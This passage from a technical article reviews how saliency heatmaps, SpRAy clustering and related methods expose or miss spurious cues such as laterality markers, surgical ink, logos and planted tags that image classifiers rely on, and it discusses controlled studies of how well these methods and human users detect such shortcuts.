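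They then looked for the shortcuts with expected gradients, a variant of integrated gradients that replaces the single black baseline with many real images:

attribution of pixel i = average of (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∂F/∂xᵢ over many baselines b and points on the line from b to x

The baselines were COVID-negative X-rays from the training set, so a map shows what distinguishes one patient's image from those of people without the disease. Real images also reduce the blind spot for black pixels that a black baseline creates.

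Some maps highlighted the lungs, which suggests that the networks had learned something about the disease. Many also highlighted laterality markers, the letters or tokens that label the left or right side of the body, which differed in style between the positive and negative sources. Others highlighted arrows and notes found only in images from publications. In one positive X-ray, the most strongly highlighted regions were the bottom corners of the image, and in another, only the diaphragm was highlighted. Radiologists don't usually look for COVID-19 at the edges of the image, the diaphragm or the outline of the heart. The researchers attribute the importance of these regions to how patients were positioned and whether the X-rays passed through them from front to back or from back to front.

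To test the markers, DeGrave and colleagues swapped them between a positive and a negative X-ray and measured how the network's predicted odds of COVID-19 changed. In the pair they present, the swap multiplied the negative image's odds by about a million (a rise of 13.85 in the natural log of the odds) and divided the positive image's odds by about 280 (a fall of 5.63).

Such numbers mean little on their own, because a very confident network may swing widely after any edit. The researchers therefore also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size between the two images. They calculated a p-value from the number r of random swaps that had a larger effect than the marker swap:

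p = (r + 1) / (1,000 + 1)

For the positive image, no random swap had a larger effect than swapping the marker (p = 0.001); for the negative image, four did (p = 0.005). This is strong evidence that the marker mattered more than an arbitrary piece of the image. But random patches are seldom as bright and sharp-edged as a marker, so the test doesn't show whether the network responded to that particular style of marker or would have responded to any bright mark in the same place. Pasting in a bright shape found in neither source would have settled the question.

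The heatmaps also highlighted the shoulders, but only in the positive images, where the shoulders tended to touch the upper border. In the negative images they sat slightly lower. In a second test, the researchers moved the shoulders and collarbones of a negative X-ray to its top corners. The log odds of COVID-19 rose by 6.57, again more than for all but four of 1,000 random patches, and the heatmap now highlighted the shoulders, which it had not done before. Shoulder position is a less obvious confounder than a marker, because a radiologist who saw a highlighted shoulder would need to compare many X-rays to realise that its height depended on the source.

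Heatmaps show what mattered in an image as it is. DeGrave and colleagues also wanted to see what would have to change for a negative X-ray to pass as positive, so they used generative adversarial networks, or GANs. A GAN trains one network to produce images and another to distinguish them from real ones, and each improves by competing with the other. The version they chose, CycleGAN, trains two generators, one to turn negative X-rays into positive ones and the other to do the reverse. It also requires that an image sent through both generators come back unchanged, which discourages the generators from replacing one patient with another.

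The generators made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as one would hope, but they also added and removed laterality markers and notes, and changed the brightness of the image borders. A GAN can reveal cues that a heatmap would blur together, because the viewer sees the altered feature and not just its location. But the GAN learns how the two sources differ, and a classifier might ignore many of those differences. When tested on the altered X-rays, the classifiers reliably assigned them to the new class. The generators must therefore have changed most of what the classifiers used, although this test doesn't separate the effect of the markers from that of the lungs.

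The half of the performance that remained on outside data may also depend on confounders. Networks trained to recognise a patient's sex, or the direction of the X-rays, could still do so at new hospitals, and the difference in shoulder position appeared in both datasets. A detector could use any of these and still pass an external test. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the performance came from signs of COVID-19. That seems plausible, but they did not measure how much the shared confounders contributed, so we don't know how small that minority is.

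### Ink and coloured patches on skin

Surgeons often mark a suspicious mole with violet ink before removing it. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) tested whether the ink misleads a melanoma detector that had been trained on more than 120,000 images and was already approved as a medical device in Europe. They photographed 130 moles, 23 of them melanomas, before and after drawing on the surrounding skin, then cropped the marked photographs to remove the ink.

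| Photographs | Melanomas detected | Harmless moles flagged as melanoma | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 22 of 23 | 17 of 107 | 0.969 |
| Marked | 23 of 23 | 58 of 107 | 0.922 |
| Marked, then cropped | 23 of 23 | 3 of 107 | 0.993 |

The mole was the same each time, so the ink must have caused most of the extra false positives. Few studies in this field have such a clean intervention test, because the researchers marked the actual skin instead of editing an image. Cropping may have had its own effect, since results were better on the cropped images than even on the unmarked ones. Input-gradient heatmaps highlighted the blue markings, but the researchers had set out to study the ink and would have found the effect without the heatmaps. They suspect that markings were common on the melanomas in the training data.

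In the ISIC archive, a large public collection of skin images, coloured patches appear next to harmless moles because one contributing study photographed children's moles with large, bright patches beside them. According to *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023), about half of the non-cancerous images in a widely used version of the data have a patch, and ordinary networks learn to rely on it, which makes them less accurate on harmless moles without one. That version originated with Rieger and colleagues, whose *Interpretations are useful* (2019) proposes penalising a network during training when its explanations conflict with what people know about the task. The method needs outlines of the patches, so someone must already have identified the confounder.

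*Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (2025) runs a more controlled test, comparing a network trained on data in which half of the harmless moles have patches with one trained on data without this bias. It takes ten melanoma images that both networks classified correctly and gradually blends patches from five other images into each, tracking how each network's prediction changes as the patch becomes more visible. But an outline of the patch does not capture everything that distinguishes these images. A patch also indicates that the patient was a child and that the photograph came from one particular study, and a network could pick up either fact from the skin itself.

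### Models trained without labels

In all these cases, people had labelled the training images. Many newer systems start from a foundation model, which has learned features from a huge collection of images without such labels. Developers add a small classifier for their own task. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) found that the features themselves can emphasise a confounder, and every classifier built on them may then rely on it.

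A foundation model has no class score to explain, so the researchers explained why it treats two images as similar. The model turns each image into a list of numbers, and the similarity is the sum of the products of matching numbers. Their method, BiLRP, computes an LRP map for every number k in the list and combines the maps of the two images:

contribution of patch p in image 1 and patch q in image 2 = Σₖ LRPₖ(p) × LRPₖ(q)

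The result is a set of lines linking patches in one image to patches in the other.

They applied BiLRP to PubMedCLIP, a model trained to match medical images with their captions, using X-rays from two of the sources in DeGrave's Dataset I. This time the collection from publications supplied negatives as well as positives. A COVID-19 classifier built on the model's features had an accuracy of 88.6%, averaged over the two classes. It classified every NIH image correctly but misclassified 10 of the 25 negative images from publications as positive. For pairs of positive X-rays, BiLRP linked the text printed on one to the text printed on the other. The researchers infer that reliance on text caused the false positives. This fits the evidence, though the maps concern PubMedCLIP and not the classifier's errors.

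The same preference appeared in CLIP, the general-purpose model from which PubMedCLIP was made. When CLIP compared two photographs of garbage trucks, it based their similarity partly on a logo in the lower left corner. The researchers confirmed this by inserting a logo into every test image in a task with eight kinds of truck.

| Source of the features | Accuracy, original images | Accuracy, logo on every image |
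|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% |
| CLIP, text-sensitive channels removed | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| Network trained with labels | 83.8% | 83.2% |

The logo hardly affected SimCLR and Barlow Twins, which learn by matching altered copies of the same photograph, without captions. Reading text helps a model match pictures to captions, so here the training method seems to have encouraged the shortcut as much as the data did. But in photographs of people holding fish, the heatmaps for SimCLR and Barlow Twins highlighted the people rather than the fish. When the researchers kept only images with people and rebalanced the classes, accuracy at naming the fish fell from 82.2% to 78.6% for SimCLR and from 83.1% to 75.6% for Barlow Twins.

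The last of their cases comes from factory inspection. A simple detector scored each product by how far its pixels differed from those of flawless examples. Ordinary heatmaps mostly highlighted the real defects, with some unexplained attribution scattered over the background. The researchers saw that the background contributions came from very fine detail only after they divided the attributions by spatial frequency, meaning how quickly brightness varies from pixel to pixel. They then switched to a method of shrinking the images that smooths such detail away. Image quality improved, but the share of defects the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%.

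### What the successes have in common

| Confounder | Heatmap method | Did the researchers already suspect it? | Intervention test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source tag on horses | LRP | No | Removing or adding the tag changed the output |
| Padding around aeroplanes | LRP | No | Different padding changed the output |
| Snow behind wolves | LIME | Yes, they put it there | None |
| Hospital token | Class activation map | They suspected the hospital, not the token | None on the token |
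| Laterality markers | Expected gradients | Partly, from earlier work on text in X-rays | Swapping markers changed the output more than nearly all random swaps |
| Ink on skin | Input gradient | Yes | Drawing on the skin raised false positives |
| Logos on trucks | BiLRP | Partly, from earlier work on labelled data | Adding logos lowered accuracy |

Apart from the snow and the padding, these cues are compact, and none of them covers what the classifier is supposed to examine. A person can also name each one at a glance, except perhaps the padding, which people overlooked. The identification codes that Telnoff and colleagues found on scanned documents in 2026 fit this description too. Shoulder height is the main exception, because it is part of the patient's anatomy and the problem is visible only when sources are compared.

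The strongest cases combine a surprising heatmap with an edit that changes the model's answer. The horse tag and the aeroplane padding are the only cases in the table where heatmaps also gave the first hint of the problem. In the others, the researchers had planted the cue, set out to study it, or had some reason to look for it. The table also over-represents successes, because a heatmap that highlights a recognisable tag makes a good illustration, and a vague glow over the lungs rarely leads anyone to report a confounder.

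## How are heatmaps searched across a whole dataset?

The researchers who missed the padding around the aeroplanes had looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes. A person can study a few dozen heatmaps carefully, but some datasets have more than 100,000 images, so it is easy to miss something. Suppose a tag influences a classifier on 1% of X-rays. A random sample of 50 has a 61% chance of containing none of the affected X-rays (0.99 to the power of 50), and someone would have to look at about 300 heatmaps for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A single odd heatmap also looks like noise, so people need to see several before they become suspicious.

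The simplest method is to average the heatmaps for each class. For the horse photographs, Lapuschkin and colleagues found that the Fisher vector classifier's average was brightest at the bottom and in the bottom left corner, where the tag was. Averaging works for a common cue in a fixed place, but a rare cue hardly shows in the average. The researchers also compared the attribution outside hand-drawn boxes around the objects with the attribution inside them. By this measure, the neural network seemed to hardly use the surroundings of aeroplanes, because most of its evidence came from the planes, but it was also using the padding.

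### Spectral Relevance Analysis

Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy, which the same researchers introduced in 2019, sorts heatmaps into groups instead of averaging them. A classifier that reaches the same answer in two different ways should produce two kinds of map, and a person then has to look at only a few from each group. The method has six steps:

1. Compute a heatmap for every image in a class. The researchers used LRP, but *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) notes that occlusion or integrated gradients would also do.
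2. Shrink every map to the same small grid by adding up the attributions within each cell. The researchers used 20 by 20 cells, and grids from 5 by 5 to 50 by 50 gave similar results.
3. Build a similarity matrix W. The entry for maps i and j is 1 if either is among the k maps most similar to the other, and 0 if not. The researchers set k to the logarithm of the number of images.
4. Build the degree matrix D, which lists along its diagonal how many neighbours each map has, and subtract: L = D − W. The result is called the graph Laplacian.
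5. Compute the eigenvalues of L, sort them from smallest to largest, and look for a sudden jump, the eigengap. The number of eigenvalues before the jump is the number of clusters.
6. Assign the maps to clusters with a standard algorithm and inspect the unusual ones. In a study of brain scans, *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025), the researchers also computed an average heatmap for each cluster.

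An eigenvalue of L is a number λ for which some list of numbers v, not all zero, satisfies Lv = λv. The list has one number per heatmap, and multiplying it by Lv gives

v · Lv = sum over all connected pairs of (vᵢ − vⱼ)²

This sum is zero only if connected maps have the same number. When the maps form groups with no connections between them, each group can have its own number, so L has one eigenvalue of zero for each group.

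Four heatmaps of 2 by 2 cells each are enough to show the calculation. The table gives the percentage of each heatmap's attribution in each cell. The classifier used a tag in the bottom left corner for X-rays A and B, and the upper lungs for C and D.

| Map | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 80 | 10 |
| B | 5 | 10 | 75 | 10 |
| C | 40 | 45 | 5 | 10 |
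| D | 45 | 40 | 10 | 5 |

The distance between two maps is the square root of the sum of their squared differences. It is 7 between A and B, 10 between C and D, and at least 82 for every other pair. With k = 1, W therefore connects A to B and C to D. Each map has one neighbour, so D has ones along its diagonal, and L is

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| **B** | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
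| **C** | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| **D** | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

Its eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, which means two clusters.

Real heatmaps rarely separate so cleanly. If B and C had a weak similarity of 0.1, the eigenvalues would be 0, 0.095, 2 and 2.105, and the jump from 0.095 to 2 would still indicate two clusters. If their similarity were 1, the eigenvalues would be 0, 0.59, 2 and 3.41, and no single jump would stand out.

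### What the clusters contained

For the Fisher vector classifier's horse heatmaps, the eigenvalues jumped after the third and again after the fourth. The four clusters corresponded to a horse with a rider, the tag in upright photographs, the tag in wide photographs, and hurdles or other riding equipment. The tag probably formed two clusters because it covers different cells when both formats are squeezed into the same square grid. The neural network's heatmaps formed a single connected group, as did the photographs themselves. SpRAy sorts heatmaps instead of images because similar photographs mostly share a scene, and a small tag barely affects how similar they are.

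Comparing eigenvalues across classes can also help decide which classes to inspect first, since a small second eigenvalue suggests more than one group. For the Fisher vector classifier, horses ranked first and boats second. The boat heatmaps showed that the classifier recognised boats by the water below them and counted parts of the boats as evidence against the class. For the neural network, aeroplanes ranked third and had several unusually large gaps between eigenvalues, which led the researchers to a small cluster of heatmaps highlighting the top and bottom borders. When they replaced the padding at those borders, random noise lowered the aeroplane score most and plain sky blue lowered it least.

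Both classifiers recognised horses more reliably in photographs with hurdles, but the network's heatmaps highlighted the jumping horse and its rider, and no hurdle cluster formed. Comparing scores alone would suggest that both classifiers relied on the hurdles. SpRAy can thus distinguish a cue that the classifier uses from one that merely occurs alongside correct classifications, if the heatmaps are right.

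### When the cue moves

SpRAy compares maps cell by cell, so it works well for a tag that is always in the same corner but less well for one that moves. Suppose each map has four cells, and one map has all its attribution in the bottom left cell while another has it all in the top right. The distance between them is 1.41, but the distance from either to a map that spreads its attribution evenly is only 0.87. Two X-rays on which the classifier used the same tag in different corners would therefore be farther apart than a tagged X-ray and one with no clear cue.

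Pahde and colleagues found this problem when they clustered a melanoma classifier's heatmaps of skin photographs. Images with a black circle around the mole, like the view through a microscope, formed their own group, but images with a ruler, which can lie anywhere, were scattered across the plot.

### Segment Attribution Tables

One response is to compare named parts of the image instead of positions. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, use a segmentation model, a separate network that outlines objects and names them, to divide each image into parts such as "eyes", "mane" and "watermark". They then calculate

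score of a part = |average attribution of its pixels|

and rank the parts within each image. Any kind of heatmap will do. Averaging a part's score over many images gives a Segment Attribution Table, in which a watermark has one row wherever it appears. Since the absolute value comes after the averaging, positive and negative attributions within a part cancel out.

When a part is missing from some images, its scores can be averaged in two ways. Relative aggregation uses only the images that contain the part, while absolute aggregation counts it as zero in the others. If a tag scores 0.5 in 5 of 100 images, relative aggregation gives 0.5 and absolute aggregation gives 0.025. Relative aggregation is therefore better for finding rare confounders, but it's important to check how many images each average is based on.

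To test the method, Hinns and Martens trained networks to distinguish horses from zebras, with a watermark in a random corner of some of the zebra photographs. They varied the share of zebra photographs with the watermark, and tested each network on clean photographs and on watermarked copies of them. The tables clearly showed the watermark's influence once 15% of the zebra photographs in the training set had one. At 25%, accuracy on the two test sets still differed by only 3.6 percentage points, though the watermark's average rank among the 12 parts was already about 2.3. The difference eventually reached 50 points, when the network classified every watermarked photograph as a zebra and every clean one as a horse.

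The tables revealed the shortcut well before accuracy did, and they still worked when the cue moved. But the researchers had told the segmentation model to look for watermarks by replacing "neck" with "watermark" on its list of parts. For ordinary classes, they had asked ChatGPT for 12 characteristic parts and edited its suggestions, and nobody would list a watermark as a characteristic part of a zebra. The segmentation model can also choose the parts itself, but it may miss a cue, misname it, or merge it with something larger. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the tables can measure a confounder researchers already suspect than that they can find a new one.

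Backgrounds are easier, because common words describe them. Hinns and Martens also used photographs of six activities, each with a typical setting, such as climbing on rock walls. They compared a network trained on these photographs with one also trained on photographs of the activities in other settings. For all three activities they present, the second network gave more weight to the person and generally less to rock, water and sea. But the person ranked first in only one of the six tables.

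### Grouping by concept instead of position

Another approach, which needs no names, uses the relevance that LRP assigns to every channel inside the network on its way back to the pixels. Each channel responds to some pattern, so taking its highest relevance over all positions shows how much that pattern mattered, but not where it was. If one channel responds to printed letters and another to cloudy lungs, two X-rays with tags in opposite corners might both give 0.8 for letters and 0.2 for cloudy lungs, so SpRAy can group them together.

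When Pahde and colleagues clustered these lists instead of the heatmaps, the scattered ruler images grouped together. In a set of chest X-rays, they had deliberately brightened 10% of the images with an enlarged heart and none of the others. The method isolated the brightened images, although brightness has no location. They also grouped the channels rather than the images, to look for channels that behaved unlike the rest. This revealed channels that responded to rulers or a bluish tint, but brightness did not stand out.

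A very common cue may not look unusual either. Prototypical concept-based explanations (PCX), from *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (2023), address this by describing each class as a mixture of several typical strategies. Pahde and colleagues applied PCX to images of the digestive tract, where an insertion tube often appears in pictures without disease. The images with a tube formed a coherent group but weren't outliers, and PCX identified a strategy whose typical examples all contained the tube. But PCX did not clearly isolate X-rays with pacemakers, which clustering had found, so someone who doesn't know what to look for would have to try both methods.

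Other methods turn a concept into a picture or a score. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) describes how to trace relevance through chosen concepts and then search for other classes that the same artefact affects. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) describes how to combine channels into a few groups that tend to matter together. A network used Chinese characters as a shortcut on some images, and one such group separated those images from others with an AUC of 0.909.

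Clustering a network's features without their relevance is a weaker test. *Cluster Paths* (2025) put a red patch on most pictures of cats and a blue one on most pictures of dogs, and the clusters of internal features split almost entirely by patch colour. Such a split shows that the network encodes the colour, but doesn't by itself show that the network relies on it.

### Judging the clusters

A cluster is only a set of images that the classifier seems to treat alike. Pahde and colleagues point out that an unusual cluster may reflect a valid but rare sign of disease, so a medical expert has to look at it. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) proposes flagging, without human labelling, concepts that a model relies on but that would rarely occur with the class in an unbiased environment. This method still requires a standard for what an unbiased environment contains, and it could also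 flag a rare but genuine sign of disease.

People may also have to mark out the clusters by hand. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) calls the number of clusters a critical decision and uses SpRAy's eigenvectors to plot the images as points, so people can see the groups. Delzer and Bender relied on such plots in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), where they tested SpRAy on known confounders using relevance from inside the network. Each dataset in the table below had two classes of 500 images, and only 10 images in each class went against the association between confounder and label. The table shows how many images SpRAy placed in these two rare groups and how many of those belonged there.

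| Task | Confounder | Placed in the rare groups | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a small square | Background brightness | 10 and 11 | 100% and 82% |
| Smiling | How opaque a watermark is | 30 and 12 | 20% and 58% |
| Cancer in tissue samples | Colour cast from the hospital | None usable, and 11 | 73% in the second |
| Blond hair | Sex | None usable | |

Only the simplest confounder gave reliable groups. Automatic clustering almost never produced usable groups, so Delzer and Bender outlined them by hand after trying many settings. They doubt that someone who didn't already know the confounder could have done the same. In the tissue samples, the method instead grouped images by a black bar that appeared in only one class. It often grouped the photographs of faces by background colour. Both could be real, unplanned confounders, but the researchers had no labels to check this.

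The watermark result is surprising, since SpRAy's first success was finding a similar tag. One difference is that every face had a watermark in the same corner, and only its opacity varied. The researchers suspect that this and the small number of exceptions made the groups harder to separate.

Clustering heatmaps by position can miss a cue that doesn't change the layout from one map to the next. If every pneumonia X-ray had the same tag in the same corner, all the maps would highlight it and form a single cluster. They would also form a single cluster if the classifier used only the lungs. An average heatmap would reveal the tag, but it would help less with a chest drain or a change in brightness, where the attribution may fall on the lungs whether or not the classifier is using the confounder.

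## Do heatmaps help when nobody knows the confounder?

In most of the successful cases, researchers had reason to suspect a cue before they looked at a heatmap. Controlled tests can show whether heatmaps also help people who suspect nothing. Researchers plant a confounder in the training images, check that the network relies on it, and see whether heatmaps reveal it. Because they know the right answer, they can count successes, misses, and false alarms (heatmaps that highlight a cue the network doesn't rely on).

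Before judging whether a heatmap missed a planted tag, researchers have to check that the network relies on the tag. If the network ignores it, a heatmap that leaves the tag dark is correct. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a simple way to test whether a classifier has learned to treat a small patch as a sign of a dog, by adding the same patch to pictures of ships. If the classifier starts calling the ships dogs, it has learned the shortcut.

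### Planting a tag, a stripe or a blur

In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks to sort hand X-rays into five stages of growth, to grade arthritis in knee X-rays from 0 to 4, and to recognise ten breeds of dog. They planted a cue in one class of each dataset: a tag with a hospital's initials, a pair of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, the cue marked the pre-puberty group, so a network could identify those children without using the bones.

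The researchers measured reliance with a spurious score:

spurious score = share of images that switch to the cue's class when the researchers add the cue

The score uses only images that lack the cue and that the network assigns to another class. If there are 100 such hand X-rays, and the network calls 90 of them pre-puberty after a tag is added, the score is 0.90. A network counted as reliant if it scored above 0.85, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for all three cues and every class. The experiment therefore compares two extremes, but a real confounder may well produce a network in between, like the mixed classifier in the opening example.

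Adebayo and colleagues computed heatmaps with input gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. They compared heatmaps using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which measures how closely two images match in brightness, contrast and pattern. Identical images score 1. They treated scores of 0.2–0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5–0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. They calculated four scores, each comparing a different pair of heatmaps.

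| Score | One heatmap | The other heatmap | Desirable value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known cue | Reliant network, image with the cue | Ideal map that highlights only the cue | High |
| Unknown cue | Reliant network, image without the cue | Normal network, same image | Low |
| False alarm | Normal network, image with the cue | Reliant network, same image | Low |
| False alarm against ideal | Normal network, image with the cue | Ideal map that highlights only the cue | Low |

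The unknown-cue score represents the case where an auditor, someone checking a finished model, has no images that contain the cue. If the heatmaps from a network that relies on the cue look just like a normal network's, they give the auditor no evidence of that reliance.

The results for the tag were as follows.

| Task | Method | Known cue | Unknown cue | False alarm | False alarm against ideal |
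|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | Input gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| | SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| | Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| | Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Knee X-rays | Input gradient | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| | SmoothGrad | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| | Integrated gradients | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
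| | Guided backpropagation | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Dog breeds | Input gradient | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| | SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| | Integrated gradients | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| | Guided backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.81 |

The known-cue scores were moderate or high for hands and dogs, so the heatmaps highlighted the tag when it was there and the network relied on it. The results for stripes were similar. Guided backpropagation had the best known-cue score in every task, but also the worst false-alarm scores.

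The known-cue scores look less impressive beside the last column, which gives the same comparison for a network that ignores the tag. For hand X-rays and integrated gradients, the score is 0.67 when the network relies on the tag and 0.46 when it ignores it. For knees and SmoothGrad, the scores are 0.49 and 0.48. For dogs and input gradients, the map resembled the ideal tag map slightly more when the network ignored the tag (0.76) than when it relied on it (0.71). Seeing a tag highlighted on a photograph of a dog would therefore tell someone almost nothing about whether the network used it.

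All four methods did badly on the blurred background, with known-cue scores from 0.13 to 0.35. Blur is generally hard to show in a heatmap. It's unclear how badly the methods failed, because a table in the paper's appendix lists scores of 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison on hand X-rays.

### Do the unknown-cue scores support the conclusion?

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps do not reveal a tag or stripe that the auditor doesn't know about. The guided backpropagation scores of 0.64 to 0.75 fit this conclusion, since they mean that the reliant and normal networks had fairly similar maps. But the other three methods scored between 0.32 and 0.42 for the tag, which is weak similarity or close to it by the researchers' own guide, and between 0.22 and 0.38 for blur. Taken literally, these lower scores mean that the two networks had quite different heatmaps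 even on images without the cue, whereas the conclusion requires similar ones.

The conclusion could still be right, because an auditor usually has only one network, with no normal one to compare it to, and an unfamiliar heatmap isn't obviously suspicious. Two networks can also have different heatmaps simply because their training started from different random values. If two normal networks also scored about 0.37 against each other, we could learn nothing about the tag from the difference between reliant and normal networks. If they scored 0.80, the shortcut would have clearly changed the heatmaps. The published tables don't include this baseline, so we can't tell from the unknown-cue scores which is the case.

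The researchers also find that the false-alarm scores are usually higher than the unknown-cue scores, and conclude that the methods are more likely to raise false alarms than to reveal a defective network. This doesn't follow, because a low unknown-cue score is a good result for a method. Two networks may also have similar maps of a tagged image only because both maps pick up the tag's sharp edges.

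The way one of the methods works is a better argument for the conclusion. The researchers computed integrated gradients with a black baseline, so if the corner of an untagged X-ray is black, the map cannot highlight it, even if the network's answer depends heavily on the tag being absent.

Adebayo and colleagues also tested whether software could propose the cue without human help, by dividing images into segments and treating each segment as a possible cue. This method isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples they tried and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

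### Could people spot the problem?

Similarity scores are a stand-in for human judgement, so the researchers also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. The participants rated how likely they would be to recommend using a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers told only one of two randomly assigned groups about possible confounders.

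Some participants saw SmoothGrad heatmaps and others saw only the predictions. Two other conditions used TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) and influence functions, which are not heatmaps. TCAV measures how sensitive a class is to a concept that a person defines with example images, such as "hospital tag". Influence functions rank the training images by how much each one affects the network's error on a given test image. The table gives the median ratings.

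| Explanation | Normal network, not told | Normal network, told | Reliant network, not told | Reliant network, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

None of the explanations led uninformed participants to conclusively reject the network that relied on the confounder. Even among participants who knew about possible confounders, only the TCAV group rejected it, and TCAV works only if someone has already thought of the right concept.

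The heatmaps may have had some effect. People who saw them gave the reliant network a median rating of 3 and the normal network a median of 4, while people who saw only predictions rated the reliant network no lower than the normal one. But a median on a five-point scale is a crude measure, and a 3 means people were undecided. A developer who is undecided about a classifier with excellent test scores might well release it.

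The result is less favourable than the husky experiment's, but the confounder in that experiment, snow behind the wolves, was easy to see, and many of the students had suspected it before they saw any heatmap.

### A friendlier result from 2020

An earlier test by some of the same researchers was more encouraging. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) placed birds against sky and dogs against a bamboo forest, then trained a network to tell birds from dogs. To check whether the network relied on the backgrounds, they gave it pictures of sky and bamboo without any animals. It assigned 97% of them to the class that had appeared with that background in training.

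They compared heatmaps from 15 methods with an ideal map that highlights the whole background and none of the animal. Thirteen methods had an average SSIM between 0.44 and 0.70. The other two, both variants of SmoothGrad, scored below 0.1.

The researchers conclude that the methods identify the background mainly from a second comparison, which produced much higher scores, from 0.78 to 0.98. It compared each heatmap with the ideal map weighted by the same method's heatmap of the background alone. A high score therefore shows that the method highlights the background in much the same way with or without an animal in front of it, which is weaker than showing that the heatmap is right. VarGrad, one of the two SmoothGrad variants, scored 0.075 against the ideal map and 0.98 against the weighted one.

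People had more trouble. The researchers asked 54 participants to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The participants saw photographs, predictions and heatmaps, and used the same five-point scale to rate how likely they were to recommend each classifier for sale.

| Heatmap | Normal network | Network relying on the background |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 4 | 2 |
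| SmoothGrad | 4 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients | 3 | 3 |

For all three methods, most participants noted that the heatmap did not highlight the part of the image they expected, yet some still recommended the defective network. They rejected networks with other defects more firmly. A network trained with wrong labels got median ratings of 1, 2 and 1, but participants overwhelmingly judged it by its wrong predictions, not by the heatmaps. They would therefore have little evidence of a defect when a shortcut produces correct predictions.

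The two studies by Adebayo and colleagues differ less than their conclusions suggest. Both found that heatmaps often highlight a visible cue in images that contain it. But every test image in the 2020 study had the cue behind the animal, so the study didn't test what an auditor would see on images without it.

### Three cues in chest X-rays

Of the controlled tests on medical images, the one by Sun and colleagues was the most favourable to heatmaps. They trained classifiers to detect an enlarged heart in X-rays from CheXpert, a large public dataset. Besides the hospital tag, they planted two other cues, one at a time. One was a set of bright vertical lines, like those that foreign material in an X-ray machine can cause, and the other was a slanted block covering part of the lower image. As with the tag, they varied the share of positive training images containing each cue from 0 to 100%.

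Their main measure, confounder sensitivity, is the share of the cue's pixels that the heatmap ranks among its top 10%:

confounder sensitivity = cue pixels in the top 10% of attributions / all cue pixels

It should be close to 0 when the training images contain no cue and rise as the network relies more on the cue. The researchers also calculated the normalised cross-correlation between an image's heatmaps with and without the cue. This is close to 1 if the two maps have the same pattern and should fall as reliance grows, because adding the cue then changes what the network uses. For both measures, they used up to 100 images whose predicted class changed when they added the cue.

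SHAP and Attri-Net came closest to this ideal. SHAP did extremely well on tags but poorly on the bright lines. Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to superpixels, since a single one can cover a small tag completely. Attri-Net handled the lines better and had the best overall balance. This classifier first computes a map for each disease, then derives its prediction from that map with a simple logistic regression. But a developer has to build the classifier this way from the start, whereas SHAP can explain a finished network.

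The researchers report that gradient-based methods did poorly, but they tested only two, Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation. Guided backpropagation highlighted the cues to a similar extent whether or not the training images had contained them. It also had the highest false-alarm scores in the more pessimistic 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues. It is the only method both studies tested, and their results for it largely agree.

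Confounder sensitivity is lenient in that it doesn't penalise a heatmap for highlighting pixels outside the confounder. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the top 10% contains about 5,000 pixels. A heatmap that includes all 200 pixels of a tag gets a perfect score even if the other 4,800 highlighted pixels are scattered over the lungs. The researchers allowed this because the network may also be using the lungs, but an auditor who doesn't know about the tag might easily overlook it. For large cues, the measure can be too strict. If a block covers 20% of the image, at most half of it can be in the top 10%, so the score cannot exceed 0.5.

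Even in the comparison with uncontaminated training data, the researchers scored only images whose prediction changed when they added the cue. The cue influenced the network on those images, so a heatmap that highlights it isn't necessarily wrong.

### Differences that people cannot see

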